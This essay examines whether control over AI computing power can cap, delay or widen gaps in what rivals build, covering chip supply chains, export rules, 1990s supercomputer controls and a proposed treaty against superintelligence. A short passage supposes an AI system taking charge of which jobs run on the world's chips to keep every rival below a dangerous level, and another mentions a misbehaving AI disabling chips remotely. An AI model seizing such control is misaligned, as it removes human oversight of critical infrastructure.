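# Does Control over Computing Power Limit What Others Can Build with AI?

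## What it means to control computing power, and four ways it could limit others

Control over computing power means the ability to decide who may use the chips that train and run AI systems. These chips are expensive physical goods made by a handful of companies, and a few American firms own most of them. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argued in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that this gives governments and companies an unusually good way to influence AI, since chips are easier to find, count and withhold than data or algorithms. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022.

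Researchers disagree about how much control over computing power can achieve. They disagree partly about facts, such as how fast the computing power needed for a given result falls. But much of the disagreement arises because "limit" can mean several different outcomes, and a controller can achieve one without achieving another.

### Compute, training and inference

Researchers call the computing power used for AI "compute" and measure it in two ways. They measure the work in a job in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single multiplication or addition. They measure a stock of chips in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one H100, a data-centre chip that the American company Nvidia released in 2022. The research institute Epoch AI, in its *AI Chip Owners* data, converts other chips by their peak speed, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times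 as fast as an H100, count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Two chips with the same rated peak speed can still perform differently in real work.

An AI model is stored as a very long list of numbers called weights. Training adjusts those numbers repeatedly until the model does well on its training data. Inference is running the trained model to answer questions or carry out tasks. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on suitable hardware without repeating the training. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues explain in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* that in many areas of AI, performance on the training objective improves predictably as developers use more computing power for training. This pattern, called a "scaling law", is the main reason people see computing power as a way to influence AI development.

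The largest training run Epoch AI has recorded, for Grok 4 from Elon Musk's company xAI, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* lists the H100's rated speed as 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. At that speed, one H100 would take about 8,000 years to complete the run, and 100,000 would take 29 days. Real runs reach only part of the rated speed, and at a third of it (an assumed figure), 100,000 chips would take nearly three months. All such totals for training compute are rough. For Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, Epoch AI gives a range from 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and labels its estimate speculative. Companies may well have completed larger runs than Grok 4's without outsiders knowing their size.

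Developers also need chips for more than the final training run. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, split its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and in 2024 most of the research share went to experiments rather than final runs. So a developer with just enough chips for one big run may lack the chips to learn how to do that run well, or to serve the resulting model to customers.

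Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a training method gets from a given amount of compute. A standard example is the Transformer, the 2017 neural-network design behind today's language models, which got far more out of about the same data and compute that others already had. Such improvements keep lowering the compute needed for a given level of capability. Chips improve as well, and the frontier (the most capable models at a given time) quickly passes what was once out of reach. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that by December 2025 a single site could repeat the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, more than twenty times a month.

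### The supply chain, from lithography to finished models

The supply chain for AI chips starts with extreme ultraviolet lithography tools, which print features smaller than a virus onto silicon. One company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes all of these tools. TSMC then fabricates nearly all leading-edge AI chips, whoever designed them, mainly at its plants in Taiwan. Each chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it from sitting idle. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make almost all of this memory, and TSMC joins it and the processor into one package.

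Supply is tighter at some of these layers than at others. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that the four main American chip designers took nearly all the world's high-bandwidth memory in the second half of 2025, and 80–85% of TSMC's advanced packaging, but only about 11% of leading-edge processor wafers. Designers can get more wafers by outbidding phone and laptop makers, but there are hardly any other buyers of high-bandwidth memory to outbid, and its three suppliers have effectively sold out. Control over memory therefore currently limits others more than control over processors does, at least when the target is a country that cannot make its own memory.

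Chip design is only slightly less concentrated. Nvidia accounted for over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Google, Amazon and AMD design most of the rest. China's Huawei, which has a separate manufacturing chain, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, according to an estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

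Most finished chips go to the very large cloud and internet companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share alone at about a quarter, or some 5 million H100-equivalents, and the share of all Chinese companies together at just over 5%. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that industry's share of AI supercomputer performance rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, while the share held by governments and universities fell.

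A count by country gives China a larger share. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The 10% is an estimate of where chips ended up, based on customs and production data. The 5% covers only what Chinese companies bought openly, so it leaves out smuggled chips and chips they rent abroad. All these shares could soon be out of date, because the capacity added worldwide each quarter has been doubling about every nine months.

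AI developers can use chips without owning them. Anthropic had access to about 1.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 but owned very little of that hardware, which it rented from Amazon and Google. OpenAI, with about 1.7 million, also rented. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) noted in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* that almost all start-ups working on advanced AI had made compute deals with large American providers. These start-ups included Mistral, which had presented itself as a European champion. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI uses 10–15% of the world's operating AI compute, and that the five best-equipped frontier developers together probably use under half.

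The last layer is access to finished models. Most customers send requests over the internet to a model whose weights stay on the provider's servers, so they never handle the chips themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic sell this access directly, and the big cloud companies sell it too, so some of the firms that own the chips also sell access to the models.

### What a controller can refuse

A controller can refuse to sell chips, or the machines and memory needed to make them. This works slowly because chips already delivered keep running and the seller cannot recall them. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between the release of a leading chip and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it, which gives a rough idea of how long existing chips stay useful for training frontier models.

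Whoever controls computing power can also refuse to rent it out, which is known as providing remote access. The provider keeps the hardware and can end the arrangement. Cloud companies see little of what customers do, but they can see how many chips customers use and when, and can ask who they are. The American rule of 16 November 2026 concerns remote access. According to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, exporters need a licence to supply chips to a data centre abroad that gives Chinese companies more than about 760 H100s' worth of compute.

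It can also refuse access to a model by keeping the model unreleased, turning away certain customers, or blocking certain kinds of request. This works only while the weights stay private. Once the developer publishes the weights, as with an open-weight model, or someone steals them, anyone with enough hardware can run the model without going through a provider.

None of these refusals can substitute for the others. A country without chips can still use a foreign model over the internet if the provider allows it. A developer turned away by every provider can still train its own model if it has chips. A controller who wants to prevent both must make all three refusals and get every other potential supplier to do the same.

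Because of that last condition, it matters who the controller is. A state can bind every company under its law, but even the United States does not host the whole supply chain. The lithography machines are Dutch, most fabrication is Taiwanese, and two of the three memory makers are Korean. A group of states can control more of the chain, and the United States and several allies already restrict exports of chip-making equipment. Heim and colleagues also discuss a more speculative arrangement in which several parties share a cryptographic "start switch", so that no large training run can begin without their joint consent.

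A company can choose to refuse customers, but it has reasons not to. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, rents part of its computing capacity to Anthropic and Google, two of xAI's direct competitors. An AI system is a hypothetical controller. It would become one if it, rather than the people nominally in charge, decided which jobs ran on a large share of the world's chips. Its aims might also differ from a state's. A government in a race may be content to stay ahead, but a system that aimed to have no rival would need to keep every rival indefinitely below the level at which that rival would become dangerous.

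### Four meanings of "limit"

A *cap* keeps others below a given level of capability for as long as the control lasts. A *delay* makes them reach that level later than they otherwise would. A *gap* is the difference in capability between the controller and the others at one moment. A *volume limit* restricts how many copies of a model others can run, or for how long, regardless of how capable the model is.

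Two invented developers, Alder and Birch, show how these limits can occur separately. Suppose that reaching a certain level of capability, such as doing a good engineer's job unaided, takes a three-month training run on 800,000 chips in the first year, and that better algorithms, available to both developers, halve the number of chips needed every year. Alder starts with a million chips and doubles its stock annually. Birch would have kept pace, but a controller friendly to Alder permanently limits it to 100,000 chips.

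| Year | Chips needed for the level | Alder's chips | Birch's chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800,000 | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| 2 | 400,000 | 2,000,000 | 100,000 |
| 3 | 200,000 | 4,000,000 | 100,000 |
| 4 | 100,000 | 8,000,000 | 100,000 |

Birch reaches that level in year 4, so the control has failed as a cap there, even though nobody evaded it and no extra chips got through. It did delay Birch by three years. Alder's advantage in chips has grown from tenfold to eightyfold over that time, so the gap has probably widened, though how much capability an eightyfold advantage provides is a separate question. The control also limits volume. If each copy of the model needs ten chips to run, Birch can run 10,000 copies in year 4 and Alder can run 800,000.

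Someone concerned with commercial or military competition could call the policy a success in year 4, while someone who feared what Birch would do with that particular capability would call it a failure, even if they agreed on every number. Heim and colleagues likewise write that the damage done by rising efficiency depends on whether relative or absolute capabilities matter more. To keep Birch below the level permanently, the controller would have to shrink Birch's stock as fast as algorithms improve, to under 50,000 chips in year 5 and under 25,000 in year 6. Otherwise, the number of chips required would have to stop falling somewhere above 100,000.

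Now suppose that Alder publishes its weights in year 1. Birch gets the capability immediately, which closes the gap for the moment, but it can still run only 10,000 copies to Alder's 100,000. How much this limits Birch depends on the task. Having a tenth of the copies is a real handicap if the aim is to replace a large part of a country's workforce, but for other purposes a few copies are enough. Bogaart and colleagues describe an offline test in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, broke into six recent versions of Firefox at a cost of about $1,000 each. Limiting the number of copies Birch can run would not prevent an attack that needs so small a budget.

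### The four views

Four views of the whole question run through the debate:

- Control can cap others, because the most capable systems will go on needing more compute than anyone can gather without the controller's consent.
- Control only delays others, because the compute needed for any given capability keeps falling and there are ways around each refusal.
- The controller's lead grows once AI systems do the work of improving AI, because whoever has the most compute can then run the most research.
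- Superhuman AI could be built without large computing power, in which case a controller of the big data centres may have no hold over the developer who builds it.

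## The case that control of computing power can cap what others build

The case for a cap rests on the claims that advanced AI needs a great deal of compute and that whoever controls compute can prevent others from getting that much. Sastry and colleagues give the standard defence of both claims, though they expect progress in hardware and software to weaken the controls and do not promise a lasting cap. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that studies the dangers of advanced AI, have since worked out what a lasting cap would require.

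### What the argument assumes

The evidence that AI needs compute is mostly historical. According to Sastry and colleagues, the compute used to train notable AI systems doubled about every six months after 2010 and grew about 350 million-fold in 13 years. The computing a dollar could buy doubled only every two to two and a half years, so most of the growth came from developers buying more chips. They continued to buy more because the results kept improving. The first other groups to reproduce GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had either a lot of compute or large grants from someone who did.

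Sastry and colleagues trace the ease of controlling compute to four properties.

Large computing clusters can be detected. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and only about 140 data centres worldwide were in the 100-megawatt class in 2023. Most buildings of that size are visible in satellite images. An owner could still hide one underground or inside another industrial site, and an inspector can learn very little from outside a data centre about what its chips are computing.

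Computing power is also excludable: whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. A chip busy with one job cannot do another, whereas anyone can easily copy a published algorithm. In the 1970s, the United States government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. A cap depends more directly on excludability than on the other three properties, which mainly help a controller exclude people reliably.

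Because compute is quantifiable, a government can write a rule with a numerical threshold and check whether people comply. Inspectors can count chips and use their rated speed to calculate the most work they could do in a month. They have no comparable measure of a research team's talent. Because the supply chain is concentrated, fewer companies and states have to cooperate to restrict access. Their refusal to supply a buyer would also be hard to get around, because a newcomer could not quickly replace the lithography machines, which took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

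These properties show that a controller can withhold compute, but not that doing so would keep anyone from a particular capability. The case for a cap therefore depends mostly on the claim that AI needs compute, which is hard to establish. The controller has to know that a result is out of reach with less compute. A scaling law cannot show this, because it covers only one method and someone may find a better one. Sastry and colleagues give an example that weakens the case for a cap. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins at a superhuman level, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, about a hundredth of what models like GPT-4 needed. They conclude that compute controls suit dangers from a small number of very large general models and may miss dangerous specialised ones.

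### The condition for a cap

Suppose *N* is the least compute that suffices for some capability, using the best methods available to the party under control. Suppose *E* is the most compute any such party can gather outside the controller's reach, whether from smuggled chips, hidden chips, clusters too small to attract notice or suppliers who will not cooperate. The cap holds for as long as

*N* > *E*

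*E* and *N* are both amounts of arithmetic, so *E* depends on how long the chips run as well as how many there are. A thousand chips running for a year do as much work as twelve thousand running for a month. In the example of Alder and Birch, *E* stayed fixed, and the cap failed once *N* had fallen to the level of *E*. Control over chips affects only *E*, so a controller who wants to stop *N* from falling has to intervene in research.

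*N* also depends on what the other party already has. For someone who has copied a finished model, *N* is only the compute needed to run it. Sastry and colleagues argue that whoever controls compute still has some leverage here, because serving a popular model takes thousands of chips in specialised data centres, and companies spend more of their compute on running models than on training them. But they estimate that a single copy may need only a few dozen chips. The argument from inference therefore supports a limit on volume, and supports a cap only on things that require running very many copies at once.

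### The supercomputer controls of the 1990s

The United States used similar controls during and after the Cold War, when it restricted exports of supercomputers, which other states could use to refine nuclear weapons, break codes and manage battles. Officials measured a machine's performance in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) and required a licence for exports above a set level.

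*Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford study for the Commerce and Defense Departments, tested whether that policy still made sense. *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (Goodman, Wolcott and Homer, 1998) restated the policy's three premises: some problems important to national security cannot be solved, or solved well, without a high-performance computer; some countries of concern have the skill to pursue those problems; and the computers have features that allow effective control.

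In practice, the licence threshold had to lie above the performance that anyone could buy anywhere and below the performance that important military applications needed. According to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, the 1995 study found important applications at about 7,000 MTOPS and again from 10,000 upwards. It also found that controlling computers below 7,000 would cost too much and become less and less effective. The range for a workable threshold was therefore narrow from the start. President Clinton based much of his October 1995 export reform on the study, and the new rules set the threshold at 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers in countries such as China, Russia, India and Pakistan.

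The threshold then rose at least seven times in ten years, according to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for Congress (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006). The table shows the threshold for China, Russia and the other countries in their group. Before 1996, the same threshold applied more generally.

| Year | Licence needed above (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
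| 1996 | 7,000 (2,000 for military users) |
| 1999, announced | 12,300 (6,500 for military users) |
| 2000 | 20,000, then 28,000 |
| 2001 | 85,000 |
| 2002 | 190,000 |

That is nearly a thousandfold rise. It happened mainly because ordinary products kept overtaking the threshold. By 2004 a new desktop computer ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, at least thirty times the level that had defined a supercomputer in 1992. Buyers could also link cheaper machines into a cluster, which a rule about single machines did not cover. American manufacturers complained that foreign competitors would make any sale they had to refuse. An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) had already described fixed thresholds as obsolete, though it was not a statement of the main panel's views.

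Buyers also evaded the controls. Russia got around the licensing rules to obtain 16 IBM computers for the laboratory where Soviet scientists had designed their hydrogen bomb, and it took two years of talks to have them moved. A Chinese military research institute bought a Sun Microsystems machine through a Hong Kong distributor. China allowed no checks on delivered computers until 1998, and by 2002 American inspectors were about 700 visits behind. In January 2001 Clinton said he favoured ending the controls because no meaningful standard was left, but an act of Congress required him to keep them.

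The episode shows how *E* can rise past *N* even when the controller has most of the market, but it is weaker evidence about *N*. The designers of the first atomic bombs used slide rules, so controlling computers could not have capped the ability to build a basic bomb. Simulating a modern warhead takes data from real nuclear tests as well as computers, and few countries have that data. Controlling computers therefore achieved less than it might for AI, where compute is closer to being the main constraint. Today's data-centre chips are also easier to tell apart from consumer goods than 1990s computers were. Sastry and colleagues estimate that data-centre chips made up less than 1% of all high-end chips produced in 2022.

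### A treaty designed to hold the cap

The most complete proposal for a cap comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at MIRI and believe that AI far beyond human ability would probably kill everyone if companies built it with present methods. Under their proposal, a coalition led by the United States and China would control computing power. The two countries would form its governing council, and each could veto decisions. Others had already proposed a compute limit. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of such plans, describes a treaty by Miotti and Wasil under which states would meet in Geneva at least once a year to revise the threshold. Scher and colleagues go further by providing a full draft text.

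The agreement Scher and colleagues propose would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, about one five-hundredth of what Epoch AI estimates was used to train Grok 4. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site and could use only techniques from an approved list. Smaller runs would be unrestricted. Further training of existing models would have a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP and had published the weights of many of them. Scher and colleagues see no way to stop people from using those published models, but think the coalition could keep people from greatly improving them.

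The hardware rules follow from these numbers. Every cluster with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to sit in a declared facility under monitoring. Governments would have 120 days to find and register all such clusters, and would update the register at least every 90 days. Inspectors would follow new chips from the manufacture of their memory and processors until installation, and any plant they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Running at half their rated speed, 16 H100s, the largest cluster that could legally go unregistered, would need about a week to perform 10²² operations, where the monitored range begins, and about two years to perform 10²⁴, where the ban begins.

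In practice, though, *E* would depend on the largest cluster that inspectors failed to find. Scher and colleagues think a site with 100,000 chips would be easy to find, and one with 10,000 probably fairly easy. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100. On the same assumptions about speed, 1,000 hidden H100s would finish a banned run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about twelve days. In a year they could perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, slightly more than the estimated total for training GPT-4. The treaty could therefore hold secret projects far below today's largest runs, but it could not guarantee that nobody exceeded its threshold.

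The agreement would also restrict research, because better algorithms would otherwise lower *N* until the chip rules no longer mattered. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. The coalition would ban work that makes general AI more capable or helps people evade the monitoring, but would allow specialised uses such as self-driving cars. To check compliance, governments would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and use their intelligence services. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

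The treaty's limits on research have the weakest foundation. Sastry and colleagues recommend controlling compute partly because algorithms and talent are so hard to control, and they rate algorithms low on both detectability and excludability. Scher and colleagues do not dispute that limiting research is difficult, but they say that limiting only compute or only research would let capabilities grow through the other. On their account, control over computing power cannot produce a lasting cap by itself.

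Officials in the 1990s raised their threshold as better hardware spread, but the MIRI coalition would have to lower its own whenever methods improved despite the research limits. Each reduction would bring smaller clusters and more people under inspection. The draft allows the head of the coalition's technical body to tighten limits immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it.

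### Why the treaty targets training

Under the treaty, people could go on running existing models. A member state would therefore give up less by joining, since it would keep its data centres and their services. Inspection would also be easier, because with 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than running models does. Inspectors could leave only slow cables in place, so that the chips could still run models but would be nearly useless for large-scale training.

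The more important reason is that a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 chips can run on a few, as Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window*. Barnett, who also works at MIRI, argues that once a dangerous model exists, a government would have to watch every small cluster that could hold it. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte. Sixteen H100s have 1.28 terabytes of memory, so a cluster just small enough to escape registration could probably run one of them.

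Deleting a dangerous model would not solve this, because ordinary training leaves many copies of the weights spread over many chips, and nobody has a reliable way to prove to a rival state that every copy is gone. If the model could do AI research, its users could also use inference to look for better algorithms, and so lower *N* without a large training run.

The treaty therefore has to come into force before anyone trains such a model. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but no one can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. They limit compute instead, and set the threshold low to leave a margin.

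### What its advocates expect to fail

Barnett lists fifteen ways governments could lose the ability to enforce such a regime and judges how hard each would be to undo.

| Area | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | | Governments cannot track existing chips; they cannot track new production | Chip owners defeat the monitoring |
| Training threshold | Algorithms keep improving; new methods appear, including longer inference | Distributed training works; limits on research fail | |
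| Dangerous models | Someone develops one; someone releases one; someone releases one that can survive on its own | | |
| Politics | | Society comes to depend on AI and support its development; the balance of power changes | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspection; states lack the will to enforce |

Barnett's table lists no hardware failure as almost impossible to reverse, though he writes in the text that very wide proliferation of hardware might be effectively irreversible. He thinks new chip production is fairly easy to monitor while so few companies make the parts, and he worries more about chips already sold. The failures he regards as nearly permanent are better algorithms, new methods and the existence of a dangerous model. All of these concern *N*, as does the least secure premise in Sastry and colleagues' argument.

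The table in his paper also shows how one failure could lead to another. Eight of the other fourteen failures could directly cause someone to develop a dangerous model, and a failure of the research limits could lead to better algorithms, new methods and distributed training (splitting one run across many separate sites). These are one researcher's judgements, without probabilities, and he has a reason to stress urgency because he wants governments to act early. But he also argues for the regime, so his doubts about the compute premise carry more weight than an opponent's would.

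A cap on superintelligence would also have to work without exception, a standard that arms control has not met. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a model for the MIRI draft, probably limited the number of nuclear states, but India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea still acquired the bomb. Scher and colleagues regard a single failure of their own treaty as comparable to a mass nuclear exchange. Their treaty would let members go beyond sanctions and disrupt a project by other means, and Barnett mentions military force for extreme cases. Scher and colleagues also accept that no government is ready to sign, and propose starting with smaller steps such as sharing information.

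### Costs and replies

Sastry and colleagues say that even much milder controls would have serious drawbacks. Reports on who uses how much compute could expose private activity or trade secrets, and a central register of them would attract spies. If an authority could switch chips off remotely, hackers or a misbehaving AI system could use the same mechanism to disable them. Identity checks that now affect a few large customers could slow much of the industry as ordinary use grows. They also warn that governments could use control over compute to suppress dissent, and that powerful companies could turn the rules to their own advantage. They cite Thierer and Howard, two critics of AI regulation, who raise similar worries about civil liberties and centralised power.

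They reply that governments should leave consumer hardware and small-scale computing alone, review the thresholds at least once a year, allow appeals to courts, and restrict compute in advance only where the possible harm is too large to compensate for afterwards. In 2024 they estimated that renting enough computing power for 10²⁶ operations, the level at which a US executive order then required reports, would cost at least $100 million, so rules at that level affect no private individual.

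This protects privacy well as long as dangerous capabilities require a lot of computing power. It also sets a lower limit on *E*, since everyone may still do whatever exempt hardware allows. If *N* falls to that limit, the government must either inspect ordinary people's computers or give up the cap for that capability. Sastry and colleagues would give up the cap and use the larger, governable data centres to prepare defences in advance. Scher and colleagues doubt that defences would be ready in time for every new weapon, so they would stop the research that lowers *N* before it falls that far.

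That choice commits them to a plan with more serious political drawbacks. They acknowledge that centralising chips, monitoring training and watching researchers could all help an authoritarian government, and that their treaty would surrender the American lead in AI. They argue that the present course concentrates power more, because a company that built a superintelligence it could control might leave one to ten people in charge of the most powerful technology in existence. This comparison is reasonable for someone who thinks superintelligence may arrive soon, but for someone who thinks it is remote, the treaty would impose surveillance and the loss of useful research now to prevent a concentration of power that may never happen.

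## The case that control delays others but does not stop them

People who think control can only delay others expect that the research the MIRI treaty would ban will continue. They expect it to reduce the compute needed for a capability until others can gather enough. The value of control then depends on how long the delay lasts and what anyone can do with that time.

### How a capability spreads

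Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, set out a simple model of this process. The performance *p* of an AI model depends on *i*, the money its developer spends on compute for training:

*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

The function *f*ₕ turns dollars into operations, so it reflects the price of hardware, and *f*ₐ turns operations into performance, so it reflects algorithmic efficiency. Both functions improve over time.

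Better algorithms reduce the number of operations needed to reach a given level of performance, and cheaper hardware reduces the price of each operation, so reaching that level requires less spending. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The same improvements also raise the performance a developer can reach with fixed spending, because it can afford more operations each year and gets more out of each. This is the performance effect.

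Performance here means what developers can measure directly, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen. A capability is something the model can do in the world, such as write working code, and it may appear suddenly once performance passes some threshold.

Pilz and colleagues describe when three kinds of developer would get a "Capability X": a large investor trying to advance the frontier, a company with a moderate budget, and an individual or small research group. At first, nobody can train a model with Capability X. When efficiency improves, the large investor gets Capability X, while the company's models improve but not enough. After more improvement the company gets it too, and eventually so does the individual, whose budget has not grown. If the capability is dangerous, the number of people who could misuse it has grown at each step, even if the large investor never let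 anyone else use its model.

Their diagram has no scale, but invented budgets give an idea of the timing. Say the three spend $100 million, $1 million and $1,000, and a dollar of training compute achieves 3.92 times as much each year (an assumed rate). The company then gets Capability X about 3.4 years after the large investor, and the individual gets it after about 8.4 years. In general,

delay in years = ln *R* / ln *g*

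where *R* is the leader's spending divided by the follower's, and *g* is the yearly growth in what a dollar of compute achieves.

The delay grows only with the logarithm of the cut, which is a large part of the case against a cap. At the assumed rate, cutting a rival's budget to a tenth delays it by 1.7 years, cutting it to a hundredth by 3.4 years, and cutting it to a thousandth by 5.1 years. If the rival also cannot buy newer chips, so that it gains only from better algorithms (a factor of 2.8 a year under the same assumptions), each tenfold cut adds 2.2 years of delay. Even very severe controls therefore delay a rival for only a limited time. As with Alder and Birch, this holds only while efficiency keeps improving.

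### Why the leader can stay ahead

The leader benefits from the same improvements as everyone else. By the time the company in the example gets Capability X, the large investor's $100 million buys what would have cost $10 billion at the start. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz add a more dangerous Capability Y, which the large investor already has when the company reaches X. As long as the budgets stay in the same proportion, the company remains 3.4 years behind, although it eventually gets every capability the leader has had.

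In practice, budgets have not grown in proportion. AI companies' investment rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, mostly at the largest investors, according to Pilz and colleagues. OpenAI spent about $4.6 million on compute to train GPT-3 in 2020 and reportedly up to $100 million on GPT-4. Large developers also disclose less about their methods than they used to. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but released almost none of this information for GPT-4 in 2023. Some of the largest firms also design their own chips, which they can use earlier and more cheaply than outsiders can. All of this lengthens the delay before others catch up, and Pilz and colleagues add in a footnote that AI able to do research could widen the lead further. But a follower who obtains the leader's model weights avoids the delay altogether.

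Followers catch up when performance reaches a ceiling. Computers have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a developer with a thousand times the budget has almost nothing left to gain. The ceiling can also be practical, as when an application only has to recognise twenty spoken commands and a model that understands rare words better would be no more useful. In either case, the performance effect stops helping the leader, while the access effect continues to help everyone else.

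A leader may keep its position after losing its technical advantage. Customers who have built their work around its product find it hard to switch, and early profits can pay for cheaper large-scale production. In directly competitive uses such as trading or litigation, being very slightly better can also bring most of the reward. None of these advantages prevents a follower from developing the same capability.

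### Whether the gap closes

Pilz and colleagues leave the exact shape of *f*ₐ open, so their model does not settle whether the leader's advantage grows or shrinks. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that it eventually shrinks, even if the leader's spending grows exponentially and the follower's does not grow at all. They measure performance by loss, a score for how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, so a lower loss is better. They take the relationship between loss *L* and training compute *C* from earlier experiments with language models:

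*L* = 1070 × *C*⁻⁰·¹⁵⁵ + 1.7

The 1.7 is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, since nobody can predict human writing perfectly. Everything above it is excess loss, which more compute can reduce. Because the exponent is small, halving the excess loss takes nearly ninety times the compute.

Gundlach and colleagues start two developers at $1,000 each, which buys about 10²⁰ operations and leaves an excess loss of 0.85. Better algorithms multiply the effective compute of both by 2.8 each year, and better hardware by 1.4. One developer goes on spending $1,000. The other multiplies its spending by 3.57 every year, a figure the paper derives from the fivefold yearly growth in training compute between 2010 and 2022. The smaller developer's effective compute therefore grows 3.92-fold a year and the larger one's about 14-fold. Putting these rates into the formula for loss gives the gap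 after *t* years:

gap = 0.85 × (0.809ᵗ − 0.664ᵗ)

The smaller developer's excess loss falls by 19% a year and the larger one's by 34%. The gap between them grows at first, peaking at about 0.20 after 3.3 years. It then narrows because the larger developer has little excess loss left to remove, while the smaller one still has plenty. By year ten the gap is down to about 0.09, although the larger developer now spends 336,000 times as much.

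This calculation starts in 2017, when, by the paper's estimate, a leading model had a budget of $1,000. That puts the peak around 2020 or 2021. For a developer with the budget of GPT-2, which cost perhaps $25,000 to $50,000 in 2019, Gundlach and colleagues put the peak in the early to middle 2020s. The date depends on the scaling law, and an older law with a smaller exponent moves the peak to roughly a decade after the start.

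It is harder to say whether a gap of 0.09 is small. Gundlach and colleagues calculate how much text an ideal observer, who can see the probabilities both models assign, would need to tell, with a 5% chance of error, which model predicts better. Their formula gives about 13 tokens (word fragments) at the peak and about 30 in year ten. The models have become harder to tell apart, but this observer would still need only a sentence or two. An ordinary user might not notice any difference, or might notice it only on unusual tasks.

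In this analysis, people who only want to use a model catch up faster than those who want to train one. The estimates Gundlach and colleagues use show the price of running a model of a given quality falling at least ninefold a year. A user with a fixed budget can therefore run a model nine times as large each year, which corresponds to about 81 times the training compute, until they can afford to run the best model. This is possible only if someone has trained that model and made it available.

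The paper's evidence from real models is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues compared the best score on a difficult multiple-choice test with the best score among models priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens, and found that the gap had shrunk considerably by 2025. When they instead grouped models by size, as a rough substitute for training compute, the gap looked constant or even growing. They also say that their argument may not apply to models that learn from their own attempts at tasks or from generated data. A model that can discover new skills may not face the natural limit of one that only imitates human text, or its limit may be much further away.

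### Measures that converge and measures that do not

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) examines how far the argument applies to measures other than loss. The team includes all three people who wrote "Meek Models", and the new paper considerably limits their earlier conclusion. Whether a small developer catches up depends on how one measures capability, and two reasonable measures of the same skill can give opposite results.

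Let *P*(*C*) be any measure of performance that changes smoothly with effective training compute and never falls as compute rises. One developer's compute grows by a factor *a* each year and another's by a larger factor *b*, both from the same start *C*₀. Fogelson and colleagues call the measure "meek" if

*P*(*b*ᵗ*C*₀) − *P*(*a*ᵗ*C*₀) → 0 as *t* → ∞

for every starting point and every pair of growth factors with *b* > *a* > 1. Otherwise they call it "mighty".

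Their simplest theorem covers every measure with an upper limit, such as a test score that cannot exceed 100%. Both developers' scores rise towards the same limit, one faster than the other, so the difference between them must shrink towards zero. The theorem also applies to loss, which has a lower limit instead.

For measures without an upper limit, the developers converge if the measure grows more slowly than log log *C*, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, and do not converge if it grows as fast or faster. The theorem also requires that the measure's growth relative to log log *C* eventually either rises steadily or falls steadily. Even very slow growth can be enough to prevent convergence, since going from 10²⁰ operations to 10⁴⁰ raises log log *C* by only 0.69.

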